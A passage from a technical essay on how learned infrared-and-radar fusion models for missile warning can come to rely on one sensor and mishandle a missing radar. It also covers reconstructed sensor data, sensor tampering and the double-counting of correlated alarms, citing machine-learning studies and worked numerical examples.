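Dominance is a different fault from correlated error. If the sensors' errors are correlated, a false infrared alarm often comes with a false radar alarm, so consulting the radar often doesn't help. In a model dominated by infrared, the radar data may correctly show an empty sky but hardly change the combined score. Counting how often the two sensors err together would not reveal this, because their errors could be independent. A fused model can therefore fail to check one sensor against the other even if premise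 2, that joint training gives the two streams shared causes of error, is false.

*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes such a case in systems that detect anomalies in colour images and depth measurements. Three models took in information at similar rates when trained on either modality alone. When trained on both, all three relied more on one modality and suppressed the other, even though it performed well by itself.

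### Why the second sensor stops learning

Suppose an infrared branch turns the infrared data x into features φ_a, and a radar branch turns the radar data z into features φ_b. One linear classifier multiplies the features by its own weights, w_a and w_b, and adds everything up with a constant c:

s = w_a·φ_a(x) + w_b·φ_b(z) + c

As before, p is the probability of an attack calculated from s, y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, and training corrects s in proportion to y − p. The chain rule then gives the change that one training step of size η makes to the radar branch's weights θ_b:

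Δθ_b = η (y − p) w_b · ∂φ_b/∂θ_b

The classifier's radar weights change by η (y − p) φ_b(z). The infrared formulas are the same, with a in place of b.

Every update contains the factor y − p. Once the infrared branch has brought p close to y, the radar branch's updates shrink towards zero, even if it has learned little. The radar branch's update also contains w_b, so a branch with little weight in the classifier learns slowly, which keeps its weight low. An early lead for one sensor can therefore grow.

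An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. The infrared reading is 2 in every attack and −2 otherwise, and the radar reading is 1 in every attack and −1 otherwise, so either sensor alone could identify every case. Each branch multiplies its reading by one weight per layer, and the product of those weights starts at 0.01 in both branches. Training stops when the combined score in an attack reaches 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98 per cent.

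| Layers in each branch | Radar's share of the score | Probability of attack if infrared reads 2 and radar reads −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98% |

With one layer, the radar weight grows half as fast as the infrared weight because its reading is half as large. With more layers, each weight's growth also depends on the other weights in its branch, so the infrared branch's lead grows faster and faster. If engineers instead trained two detectors separately until each reached a score of 4, and then added the scores, the conflicting readings would cancel, giving a probability of 50 per cent.

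Theorists have proved a similar result for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps. These networks go through a phase of learning from one modality alone. According to *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026), the length of this phase depends on the network's depth and initial weights. The later the network joins the modalities, the longer the phase lasts, and a long phase can leave a permanent bias. Late fusion gives an officer a separate radar score to read, but it also makes that score more likely to be poor.

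### From overfitting to competition

Researchers first noticed the problem as a loss of accuracy. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained and tested networks on Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos of 400 human actions. A network that used only the picture frames classified 72.6 per cent of the videos correctly. Adding sound reduced this to 71.4 per cent, and adding both sound and a measure of motion reduced it to 70.0 per cent. This is odd, because the joint network could have matched the frames-only network by giving the extra data no weight.

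Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold only in the training data. The joint network did better than the picture-only network on the training videos but worse on new ones. Sound overfitted fastest, although a network using sound alone was right only 19.7 per cent of the time. Joint training can therefore go wrong because the weaker modality does harm, as well as because the better one dominates. Joint training does not always reduce accuracy, however. On a collection of sound events, the joint network's mean average precision was 36.5, against 29.1 for the better single modality.

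*Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* (2021) tested the video branches of jointly trained networks alone and found that none could correctly classify more than 40 per cent of its training examples. The stronger modality can fit nearly all the training data while the weaker one is still undertrained.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that this can happen in a simplified late-fusion network. Each class of object has one identifying feature in each modality, and the network's random initial weights match one of the two slightly better. That match then grows much faster, and the error has nearly gone before the other can catch up. A modality with a much stronger signal is more likely to win, but the weaker one always has some chance. The modalities compete separately for each class. If the same thing happened in missile warning, a model might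 rely on infrared for one type of missile and on radar for another, and a test on one type would be a poor guide to the rest.

The theorem is weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. It guarantees that the losing branch, used alone on a task with K classes, will have an error rate of at least 1/K, which they call "almost random guessing". But a random guess among K classes is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time. For a large K, the proof shows only that the losing branch fails on some cases, not that it has learned nothing. Their experiment with pictures and text is more striking, because the picture branch's accuracy fell to zero on some categories of item, such as "fabric", after joint training.

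Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that a network relies on whichever modality it can learn from fastest. They trained networks to recognise hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements. Each network had one branch for colour and one for depth, with layers that passed information between them. In one network, cutting off the depth information reduced the colour branch's accuracy by 63 per cent, while cutting off the colour information reduced the depth branch's accuracy by only 1 per cent.

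They also gave networks two identical copies of the same data. Many still relied mainly on one copy, and which one varied at random between training runs. One sensor can therefore dominate even when neither is better than the other. The gesture networks were slightly more accurate than the best single-modality network, 79.8 per cent against 77.6, so an engineer who checked only the combined accuracy would have seen an improvement.

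Other researchers have looked elsewhere for the cause. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves, again for a simplified model, that joint training learns fewer features from each modality than separate training does. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces the problem to units in the fusion layers that respond to features of both modalities at once. *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) cites recent studies that attribute the problem to correlation between the modalities. If that is right, missile warning is especially prone to it, because infrared and radar recordings of the same real launches would be strongly correlated.

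*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that the first part of training largely determines how a network combines its sources, even when they are as similar as the two images of a stereo pair. It recommends training on all modalities from the start, because networks that begin with one fail to learn information that only the combination contains. For a warning system, this advice has a drawback, because a radar branch trained alone first would be more useful as a separate check.

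### Remedies and their measured gains

Wang and colleagues gave each branch its own error measure in addition to the joint one and chose the weights by measuring how fast each overfitted. This raised the accuracy of the picture-and-sound network on Kinetics from 71.4 to 74.7 per cent, whereas giving all three error measures equal weight did worse than plain joint training. In the successful version, the sound branch's own error measure had a weight of 0.014, against 0.630 for the picture branch, so the method improved the combined answer while doing little to make the sound branch accurate by itself. *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* found that video branches trained with this method also stayed below 40 per cent on their own training data.

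Gradient modulation changes the size of the updates instead. In the version by Wei and colleagues, the training program estimates which modality currently contributes more to the right answer and reduces the updates to that modality's branch, which leaves more error for the other branch to learn from. They also propose a form of modality dropout that randomly removes the dominant modality's features during training, more often when the imbalance is larger.

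Wu and colleagues tested a guided method, which favours the modality that is learning more slowly, and a random one similar to modality dropout. On gestures, plain joint training scored 79.8 per cent, the random method 79.9 and the guided method 80.2. The gains were much larger on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the answer during training but hardly at all in the test. On these digits, plain joint training scored 45 per cent, the random method 74 and the guided method 91, while a network given only the grey images scored 99.

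Making the weaker branch's updates larger helps less than one might expect, because the dominant modality also changes their direction, as Fan, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *PMR*. As training went on, the angle grew between the joint update and the update that would have helped each branch alone. They added an error measure that uses each class's average features in a single modality, so the other modality cannot affect it. Wei and Hu later addressed a similar conflict between the joint and separate error measures by looking for updates that reduce both. On a set of videos with sound, their method produced a video branch more accurate than one trained alone, which earlier methods had rarely achieved.

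*MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each modality its own weights and error measure, and lets the modalities exchange information only in certain later layers. On four tasks with recorded Japanese conversations, it scored 7.4 points higher than a fused network on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common categories equally. But it also trains each modality according to its estimated relevance to each task, so a radar that seemed redundant would receive little training.

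*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* recommends another remedy, using the modality that the network has learned well to help train the one it underuses. This could do harm in missile warning. If infrared were used to train radar in this way, the radar branch could inherit the infrared branch's mistakes, which would replace the dominance problem with correlated errors.

Vo and colleagues attach a probe to each branch. The probe is a small classifier that measures how well the branch's features identify the answer, without affecting the branch. They then enlarge the weaker branch's training updates, at most doubling them. They also retrained several older methods under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on recordings of acted emotions (CREMA-D), two collections of videos with sound (AVE and Kinetics-Sounds) and a collection of spoken opinions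 (CMU-MOSI).

| Method | CREMA-D | AVE | Kinetics-Sounds | CMU-MOSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 61.6 | 86.5 | 79.1 | 72.4 |
| Weighted separate losses, from Wang and colleagues | 61.1 | 87.1 | 77.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient modulation | 69.1 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Non-conflicting updates, from Wei and Hu | 65.5 | 86.4 | 78.2 | 72.7 |
| Probe-guided boost | 62.7 | 87.4 | 79.2 | 71.9 |
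| Probe-guided boost with gradient modulation | 71.5 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

The large gains are all on CREMA-D, where the gap between the branches was widest. There the combined method also had the effect a warning system would need, raising the weaker branch's probe accuracy by 9.4 points while lowering the stronger branch's by 0.8, which reduced the gap to less than a fifth of its former size. The weighted losses from Wang and colleagues made the weaker branch worse.

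The combined method can also do worse than plain joint training. It scored 4.6 points lower when Vo and colleagues trained both branches from random weights on the roughly 4,000 videos in AVE. They blame the part of the method that reduces the stronger branch's updates, since both branches were still undertrained. Paired infrared and radar recordings of launches would also be scarce.

### Whether the balancing methods deliver balance

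Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, are more sceptical. They compared several balancing methods on two collections of opinion videos, with five training runs for each setting. None of the methods reliably beat plain late fusion. With sound and video from CMU-MOSI, every method lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 7.6 points. With text and video, the best gain was 1.2 points.

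They attribute this to the methods measuring how fast a modality fits the training data, which may have little to do with how useful it is on new data. They tested this on an invented task with one easy-to-fit modality and one harder one. When the easy modality carried a real signal, gradient modulation reduced accuracy on new data from 99.2 to 97.4 per cent. They then changed the task so that the easy modality gave the right answer in training but not afterwards. Accuracy on new data was 10.1 per cent both with plain joint training and with gradient modulation, although the harder modality still carried useful information.

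The last result is the most worrying for missile warning. If the infrared data for every simulated attack had a quirk that real attacks lacked, a model could learn the quirk, score perfectly in training and make little use of the radar data. Gradient modulation might not prevent this. However, Kaffeza and colleagues studied small networks and sentiment data, and in the digit experiment by Wu and colleagues, balancing largely overcame a similar shortcut. The evidence supports testing a balancing method on each new task rather than assuming that it will work.

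### Infrared and radar in a warning model

No public experiment has measured sensor dominance in a model that fuses infrared and radar for missile warning, so applying these findings to such a model is an inference.

Infrared seems more likely to dominate. The plume of an ordinary ICBM is far brighter than the background, so a network could learn to detect launches from it quickly. Engineers also have many more infrared recordings. If they trained the infrared branch on those first and then trained both branches on the rarer paired recordings, p would already be close to y when joint training began, and the radar branch would receive little correction. The radar branch would also learn nothing from recordings of the first minutes of a flight, because the missile would still be below the radar's horizon.

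Radar could dominate if the model were trained to predict whether a missile was heading for North America. A simulated radar track would give the missile's speed and direction with almost no noise, while the brightness of its plume would carry little information about its target. The infrared branch might then learn very little. The model could raise an alarm over an old rocket body on the radar, like the one detected at Mount Hebo in 1979, even though the satellites detected no plume.

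How much the radar branch learns depends heavily on how many infrared mistakes the training data contains. Suppose the infrared branch has fitted 9,990 of 10,000 examples, leaving an error of 0.001 on each, and the other ten are sunlit clouds that it classifies as launches, with an error of 0.95 each. Those ten clouds then account for about half of the total error from which the radar branch can still learn. But missile warning has few recorded false alarms, and a large network could memorise ten clouds from their infrared data, after which the radar branch would learn little from them. Engineers could add simulated examples, but they would need to know which kinds of false alarm to simulate.

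Two models with the same design and training data could, by chance, end up relying on different sensors, so the military would have to test the particular model it meant to use, and test it again after any retraining.

### When unequal use removes the check

A defender of fusion could reply that a model ought to rely more on the better sensor. This is often right. In the earlier worked example, when radar readings in an attack averaged 2 instead of 4, the best rule counted infrared twice as heavily. Ignoring the radar altogether is optimal only if, once the infrared reading is known, the radar reading never changes the probability of an attack:

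P(attack | x, z) = P(attack | x)

Infrared and radar do not meet this condition. If a missile would already have risen above the radar's horizon, an empty radar screen means an attack is much less likely, whatever the satellite detects.

Engineers need to know whether a neglected sensor is uninformative or only undertrained. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these cases and would amplify a sensor that produced only noise. Training a separate detector on the radar data helps to distinguish them. If that detector works well but the radar branch of the joint model doesn't, the joint training is at fault.

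Kaffeza and colleagues suggest that balancing methods may neither help nor harm when one modality dominates and the others add no information, when the fastest modality to learn is also the most useful, or when the best weights are about the same for every example. The last condition clearly does not hold in missile warning, where the radar should get no weight while a missile is below the radar's horizon and a great deal once the missile should be visible. A balancing method that applies one correction to the whole radar branch does not address this variation.

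Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how much the radar matters. Suppose a model using infrared data alone is wrong once in 100,000 looks. A jointly trained model that did not use the radar would lose at most 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, far too little for any of the experiments above to detect. But with a look every ten seconds, it could give a false alarm about every 12 days, and using the radar might have prevented nearly all of them.

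Whether the radar can still block an alarm depends on the range of the two scores. If a(x) is the infrared score, b(z) the radar score and T the alarm threshold, the radar can always block only if

highest a(x) + lowest b(z) + c < T

Even when a model uses both sensors equally, one can set off the alarm alone. The summed-evidence rule in the earlier example gave the two sensors equal weights, but an infrared reading of 7 still set off the alarm when the radar read 0. A system could also count infrared ten times as heavily as radar and still let radar block any alarm, by requiring a minimum radar score before it sounds.

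That minimum is useful only if the radar branch can distinguish an attack from an empty sky by itself, which a balancing method could help it do. Engineers should judge such a method by the radar branch's own false alarms and missed detections, because the combined score can improve while the radar branch gets worse.

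## When one sensor is missing, degraded or deceived

A radar cannot confirm a satellite's detection until the missile rises into its view. Marsh put this second detection at 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. Until then a fused model would have only infrared data, for 18 to 32 per cent of an ICBM's half-hour flight and 46 to 79 per cent of a submarine missile's twelve-minute flight. In most other fields a missing sensor is an occasional fault, but a warning model would have to work without radar data at the start of every real attack, and its behaviour then would determine the first report that officers received.

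### Three reasons for blank radar data

Radar data can be blank for three reasons, and each calls for a different conclusion.

- The supposed missile is still below the radar's horizon, so the blank is no evidence either way.
- The radar is out of service. This is no evidence either, unless an attacker put it out of service.
- The missile should be visible, but the radar has searched the right place and found nothing. This is strong evidence against an attack.

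Many models would receive the same input in all three cases. *BALM* (2026) gives a common formal set-up in which zeros replace the data from any missing sensor. But zero is not always a neutral value. In the earlier worked example, radar readings averaged 0 without an attack and 4 with one, so the neutral reading was 2. If a real missile is below the horizon and the infrared sensor is working normally, the summed-evidence rule detects the attack 0.3 per cent of the time when the system replaces the missing radar reading with 0, and 24 per cent of the time when it uses 2.

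Training on such blanks can cause the opposite error. Suppose a radar detects 99.9 per cent of missiles above its horizon. A blank is then about 1,000 times more probable without an attack than with one. But if 30 per cent of the launch recordings used in training come from before the missile was visible to the radar, and zeros stand in for the radar data, the network learns a ratio of only about 3. A blank then becomes about 300 times weaker as evidence that an infrared alarm is false. A network might partly correct for this by estimating the missile's flight time from the infrared data, since the zeros don't contain that information.

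Engineers can add a marker for missing data. *MuteBench* (2026), which tests six fusion designs mainly on medical data, uses one marker for a missing channel and another for gaps within a channel. A warning model would also need a marker for whether the radar could yet detect a missile on the infrared track. Engineers could calculate this from the missile's estimated position, the radar's location and the Earth's curvature. Without this marker, the model would mark a working radar as "present" during the first minutes of an attack and treat its lack of detections as evidence that the attack is not real.

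The cause of the gap matters too. *ICYM2I* (2025) calls data "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on what has been observed. *Cross-Modal Alignment via Variational Copula Modelling* (2025) relies on this assumption to generate stand-ins for missing data. The early radar gap roughly fits the assumption, because the infrared track indicates how high the missile has climbed, but gaps caused by sabotage or by damage from the attack itself do not.

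Marsh points out that a submarine-launched missile could destroy many of the ground sensors. If simulated attacks include such losses, the model may learn to treat a radar outage as a sign of attack. For example, if the radar is off in 20 per cent of simulated attacks and 1 per cent of quiet periods, the model would multiply its estimated odds of an attack by 20 even when the radar is only under repair. NORAD's crisis procedures once allowed a similar inference.

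### Ways of coping with a missing sensor

Besides filling the gap with a constant, engineers can use modality dropout, which removes a sensor from some training examples. Chowdhury and colleagues trace the method to a 2015 paper by Neverova and others. *A Deep Learning-based Radar and Camera Sensor Fusion Architecture for Object Detection* (2020) describes an early use with radar, in which blanking the camera data during training pushed the network to rely more on the radar.

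In missile warning, dropout that removes the infrared data would force the radar branch to learn to recognise a missile by itself, which would make it a better check on the infrared. But dropout that removes the radar data while keeping the label "attack" would train the network to report an attack from infrared alone.

Another approach is to have a sub-model for each combination of sensors. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes a driving system with one sub-model for cameras, one for lidar and one for both. If each verdict came from exactly one sub-model, an officer could at least tell when radar had played no part. The paper also describes a system that predicts a sensor's missing data from its recent history, but this would not help with a missile the radar had never detected.

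The remaining approach is to reconstruct the missing data. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025), a study of brain scans, lists three ways to do this: generate the missing scan, generate its features inside the network, or borrow data from similar past cases. It warns that poorly generated data can add noise and that a network can overfit to it.

### Reconstructing the radar data from the infrared data

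Reconstruction is the worst of these methods for confirming an attack, because it generates the second witness from the first. Let r(x) be a radar reading that a network has estimated from the infrared reading x. Since r(x) depends only on x,

P(x, r(x) | attack) / P(x, r(x) | no attack) = L₁(x)

where L₁ is the likelihood ratio for infrared alone. The reconstructed reading is therefore worth nothing as extra evidence.

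A system that treats it as a real measurement can lose the whole benefit of the both-sensors rule. In the worked example, suppose engineers train the reconstruction network on equal numbers of launches and quiet periods. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

r(x) = 4 × P(attack | x)

If a fault pushes the infrared reading to 7, the network estimates a radar reading of almost exactly 4, which is above the radar's alarm threshold of 3.09. The real radar reading of 0 would have blocked the alarm. Every infrared reading that sets off the infrared detector also produces an estimated radar reading that sets off the radar detector, so the rate of confirmed false alarms rises from one in a million looks to one in a thousand. With a look every ten seconds, there would be a confirmed false alarm about every three hours instead of three a year.

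The reconstructed data may also look convincing. *SAR-TopoGuard* (Sobya, 2026) studies programs that turn satellite radar images into pictures resembling photographs. Many different scenes fit the same radar image, so these programs add plausible fields and roads that the radar data do not support. *Missing No More* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating infrared information from ordinary photographs improves detection when the infrared camera is missing, but warns that generating infrared images directly can produce "hallucinated patterns".

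*Hierarchical Semantic Learning for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Missing Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that when only one source is available, the reconstruction depends entirely on it. This is always the case when one of two sensors is missing. The most useful radar data are also the hardest to reconstruct. *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) notes that radar provides instantaneous velocity, which a camera image does not contain. An infrared image of a plume does not contain it either.

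Labelling the generated data helps only partly. *CERD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reconstruction methods pass generated data on as if they were measured. The paper's own system diagnoses brain disorders from four kinds of data. It marks each kind as observed or generated and learns how far to trust the generated ones. The tests used patients with complete records and hid one kind of data at a time. The contribution of genetic data to the Alzheimer's diagnosis fell from 27.5 per cent when measured to 16.8 per cent when generated. For attention deficit disorder, the contribution of behaviour and environment fell from 34.6 to 25.5 per cent. The generated data therefore kept 61 and 74 per cent of the measured data's contribution. Part of what they kept is an artefact of the measure, which divides the contribution of some branches equally among all their inputs.

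Engineers who care mainly about accuracy would have little reason to keep the labels, since removing them lowered macro-F1 by less than one point in Wan and colleagues' experiments. Wan and colleagues also found that a training method producing less faithful reconstructions gave better Alzheimer's diagnoses, scoring 64.6 against 61.7. This is a reasonable trade in medicine, where a patient's other test results help predict the missing one and nobody uses the prediction as a second opinion. A radar check does serve as a second opinion, so it needs the actual measurement.

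*RHEA* (2026), a method for grouping items that have both pictures and other data, replaces a picture's features when the picture is missing and also when the program rates it as unreliable. It rebuilds the features from the pictures of neighbouring items, not from another kind of data. But a warning model with a similar rule might rate a working radar as unreliable because its data conflicted with the satellites' data, and replace a reading that showed no missile with a reconstruction that showed one.

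### Accuracy after losing a sensor

The best public experiments come from driving, where researchers combine cameras with lidar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested several detectors with each sensor removed in turn. The table gives mean average precision, in per cent, for one of them, the widely used BEVFusion.

| Version | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost |
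|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Modality dropout alone | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| Full method for sensor loss | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |

A detector designed to use only cameras scored 32.6, far better than the ordinary fused detector did when it lost its lidar but still had working cameras. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to modality dominance by the lidar.

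The full method solved most of the problem. It trains a camera-only path first, then the parts that combine the sensors, and finally the whole network, with lidar missing from a quarter of the examples and cameras from another quarter. The trained network matched the camera-only detector when lidar was lost. Leaving sensors out of training examples without the staged training helped much less, and it also lowered accuracy when both sensors worked.

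The network also needed training on each kind of loss. When Zhang and colleagues never removed lidar during training, the network scored only 5.2 when tested without it. A warning model trained with missing radars but never with a failed satellite could have the same weakness.

One part of the network sets the weight given to a version of the camera data that depends on lidar. This weight averaged 0.81 with all sensors working and still about 0.49 with no lidar at all. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weight is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. An officer could not use a similar weight in a warning model to tell whether the radar was working.

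*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) got a similar improvement with a simpler design, which skips the fusion step when a sensor is missing. It scored 67.4 per cent with both sensors, 64.5 with lidar alone and only 20.0 with cameras alone. Ordinary BEVFusion scored 56.4 with lidar alone. *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with modality dropout, kept 85 per cent of its precision without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. Neither paper compares its model with a detector trained on one sensor from the start, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss a separate detector would have avoided.

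Fusion just before the output can be fragile too. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested it on Reddit text and tables. The error rate was 22.7 per cent when both sources worked and 45.0 per cent when the text failed, compared with 29.4 per cent for the better single source. Weighting each source by its confidence made no difference, because the failed source's confidence stayed high. Weighting by an estimate of competence reduced the error to 30.9 per cent, but gave no improvement on a second dataset.

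### Noise and misalignment

A faulty sensor can do more harm than a missing one. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that corrupted data from one sensor reduced the accuracy of leading systems by 5 to 16 points on a test of recognising objects and surfaces in three dimensions. It also describes a network that estimates each sensor's reliability. When a sensor failed, this network lost 1.2 points, while an existing system lost about 5.

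Detection can also suffer when both sensors work but the system matches their data wrongly. Essl and colleagues measured a combined detection score of 0.70 with both camera and lidar working, and the same score with lidar alone. The score fell to 0.44 when the camera and lidar data were badly misaligned in space and to 0.47 when they were badly misaligned in time, so in both cases the detector would have done better without the camera.

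Marsh writes that a missile warning system may display two launches if a satellite and a coastal radar place the same launch in different spots. A learned fusion model could instead merge a false infrared detection with a radar detection of a harmless object, so that each seems to confirm the other.

### Deceiving one sensor

Tampering differs from ordinary noise because someone chooses the false data for its effect. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested five fused models, tampering with one sensor at a time. The worst camera tampering reduced the precision of one object detector by about 25 per cent, and the worst radar tampering by 8 per cent. For a model that estimates distances, camera tampering made the average error more than five times as large, while radar tampering raised it by 13 per cent. The study did not test camera-only or radar-only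 models, so it cannot show whether fusion reduced or increased these effects.

Radar tampering has little effect because these object detectors typically use the camera to propose objects and then discard any radar data that do not match. For the same reason, losing true radar data also does little damage. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered the same detector's precision by only 3 per cent. If a warning model used infrared to propose launches and radar only to refine them, an empty radar screen might hardly affect its output, and the radar could never raise an alarm by itself.

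Sensor fusion is also vulnerable to timing errors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites an attack in which a delay of a single lidar frame cut a fused detector's precision by 88.5 per cent. Essl and colleagues found far smaller losses from accidental delays, so tests with random faults may underestimate the damage from deliberate attacks.

*Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* provides some contrary evidence involving infrared. Its drone detector, which combines thermal and ordinary images, lost very little accuracy when either kind was degraded. However, every image in the dataset contains exactly one aircraft, so the test can't measure how often a degraded sensor would cause the system to report an aircraft in an empty sky, which is the error that matters most in nuclear warning.

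### Whether a warning model should degrade gracefully

A system degrades gracefully if it keeps most of its accuracy after losing a sensor. A car should do this, because it still has to avoid pedestrians when its lidar fails. But NORAD's rule is that one type of sensor should not be enough for a high-confidence report. A fused model that gave nearly the same attack score without radar would break that rule, however accurate it was. It would also have to either allow more false alarms or miss more attacks, because in the worked example one sensor alone missed most attacks at the allowed false-alarm rate.

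It would also be a mistake to ignore infrared reports until radar confirms them. An infrared report alone can justify preparing bombers for take-off, and Marsh notes that commanders can recall bombers but not ICBMs. When a system has only one sensor left, it makes sense for it to keep supporting reversible steps and stop supporting irreversible ones.

Without radar data, a single attack score would overstate the confirmation if it were high and might hide a real launch if it were low. The model could instead report a launch score and whether the radar cannot yet detect the missile, is out of service, has searched and found nothing, or has detected it. Engineers using modality dropout could also label launches without radar data "unconfirmed" instead of "attack". To guarantee the right answer, they would still need a fixed rule that withholds confirmation unless real radar data support it.

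If a warning requires both sensors, an enemy could prevent confirmation by disabling the radar. If the model can instead keep working with one sensor, deceiving that sensor might be enough to produce a convincing false alarm. The false alarm is the greater danger, for the same reason that favours requiring both sensors.

Engineers could test a model for this by replaying the same strong infrared recording with each radar state. The model should report an unconfirmed launch when the missile is below the radar's horizon or the radar is off, and should withdraw the warning or flag a conflict when the radar has searched properly and found nothing. Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute for this test. *MissMAC-Bench* (2026), for example, tests emotion-recognition models with missing data, but lists noisy inputs and correlated gaps as omissions, and a real attack could easily produce both.

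## Counting the same evidence twice

A system that reconstructs radar data from infrared data and then treats the result as a radar detection counts the infrared evidence twice. The same mistake is possible with two working sensors. If their errors have a common cause but the rule that combines their reports assumes independence, the system will give their agreement too much weight.

### Two alarms and the odds of an attack

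The odds of an attack are its probability divided by the probability of no attack. By Bayes' theorem, the correct odds after two alarms are the odds before any alarm, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the first alarm and then by the likelihood ratio of the second alarm given that the first has sounded.

Suppose the odds of an attack start at one in a million, and each detector is almost certain to detect a real attack and has a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand. The first alarm is then about 1,000 times as probable in an attack as without one, so it raises the odds to 1 in 1,000. The effect of the second alarm depends on c, the probability that the second detector gives a false alarm when the first has given one. The odds after both alarms are 1/(1,000c).

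| Chance of a second false alarm, given the first | Odds of attack after both alarms | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | Even | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Certain (the second copies the first) | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

A rule that assumes independence gives even odds in all four cases. In the third case it overstates the odds a hundredfold, although the correlation between the false alarms is only about 0.1. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the mistake, because each would still have a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand.

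Researchers who study how to combine expert opinions have known for decades about the problem of counting the same evidence twice. According to the summary in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), anyone combining reports has to model the dependence between them separately from the reliability of each source, and a second expert who draws on the same source as the first adds little.

People can make this mistake without a computer. According to Blair, NORAD could count strategic intelligence as one of the two sources needed for high confidence. Suppose intelligence reports in a crisis have led a commander to raise the estimated odds of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. A single infrared alarm then makes the odds even. If the commander now counts the same intelligence reports as the second source, the odds appear to be 1,000 to 1 in favor of an attack.

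### Weighting separate verdicts

In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, Chair and Varshney (1986) worked out the best way to combine yes-or-no verdicts from detectors that already exist. Let d be the probability that a detector alarms in an attack, and f the probability that it alarms without one. The Chair-Varshney rule adds up one number per detector:

ln(d/f) if the detector alarms

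ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)) if it does not

The system reports an attack if the total exceeds a threshold. With d at 0.999 and f at 0.001, an alarm adds 6.9 and silence subtracts 6.9. One alarm and one silence cancel, which leaves the odds at one in a million. Two alarms add 13.8, which raises the odds to even. A faulty infrared reading counts as one alarm, however extreme it is, so it can no longer outweigh a silent radar as it did when the summed-evidence rule added raw readings.

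The survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) states that the rule is optimal only if the detectors are fixed, their verdicts are conditionally independent, and engineers know d and f for each detector. Even then, it is the best only among rules that use nothing but the verdicts. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds that the rule requires knowing how harmful each kind of error would be and the prior probability of the event, which for nuclear attack is a guess.

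The survey also shows how to allow for errors on the line that carries a verdict. Suppose each line has a one-in-1,000 chance of reversing the verdict. If the two lines fail independently, the false-alarm probability of each received verdict roughly doubles, and two alarms leave the odds at 1 to 4 instead of even. If both verdicts travel over one line, and a single fault reverses both, each verdict is individually as reliable as it would be with separate lines. But the odds after two alarms are about 1 to 1,000, as if one detector had copied the other. The chip that failed in June 1980 was in NORAD's communications equipment, where this kind of fault could occur.

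*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated decisions by adding correlation coefficients. When these are all zero, the extended rule reduces to the original. For two detectors with the same false-alarm probability f, the covariance C in the earlier formula for joint false alarms becomes ρf(1 − f), where ρ is the correlation between their false alarms. A correlation of 0.001 halves the odds of an attack after two alarms. Two detectors need one coefficient for attacks and one for quiet periods, but ten detectors need 1,013 for each.

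The coefficients are hard to find. Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018) note in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* that earlier rules for correlated verdicts need the joint statistics in advance, which engineers generally do not have. Their own method estimates the dependence from data, so it needs plenty of data. It uses copulas, which are functions that describe how quantities vary together separately from how each varies alone. In one of their simulations, where three sensors had strongly correlated noise, the Chair-Varshney rule did worse than random guessing, and the copula method did only slightly better than guessing. Those sensors could have false-alarm probabilities as high as one in ten, so the simulation is a much harsher test than missile warning would be.

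Rare alarms are also more sensitive to correlation than ordinary measurements are. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard result for k measurements with bell-shaped errors of equal size and a correlation of ρ between each pair. Together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

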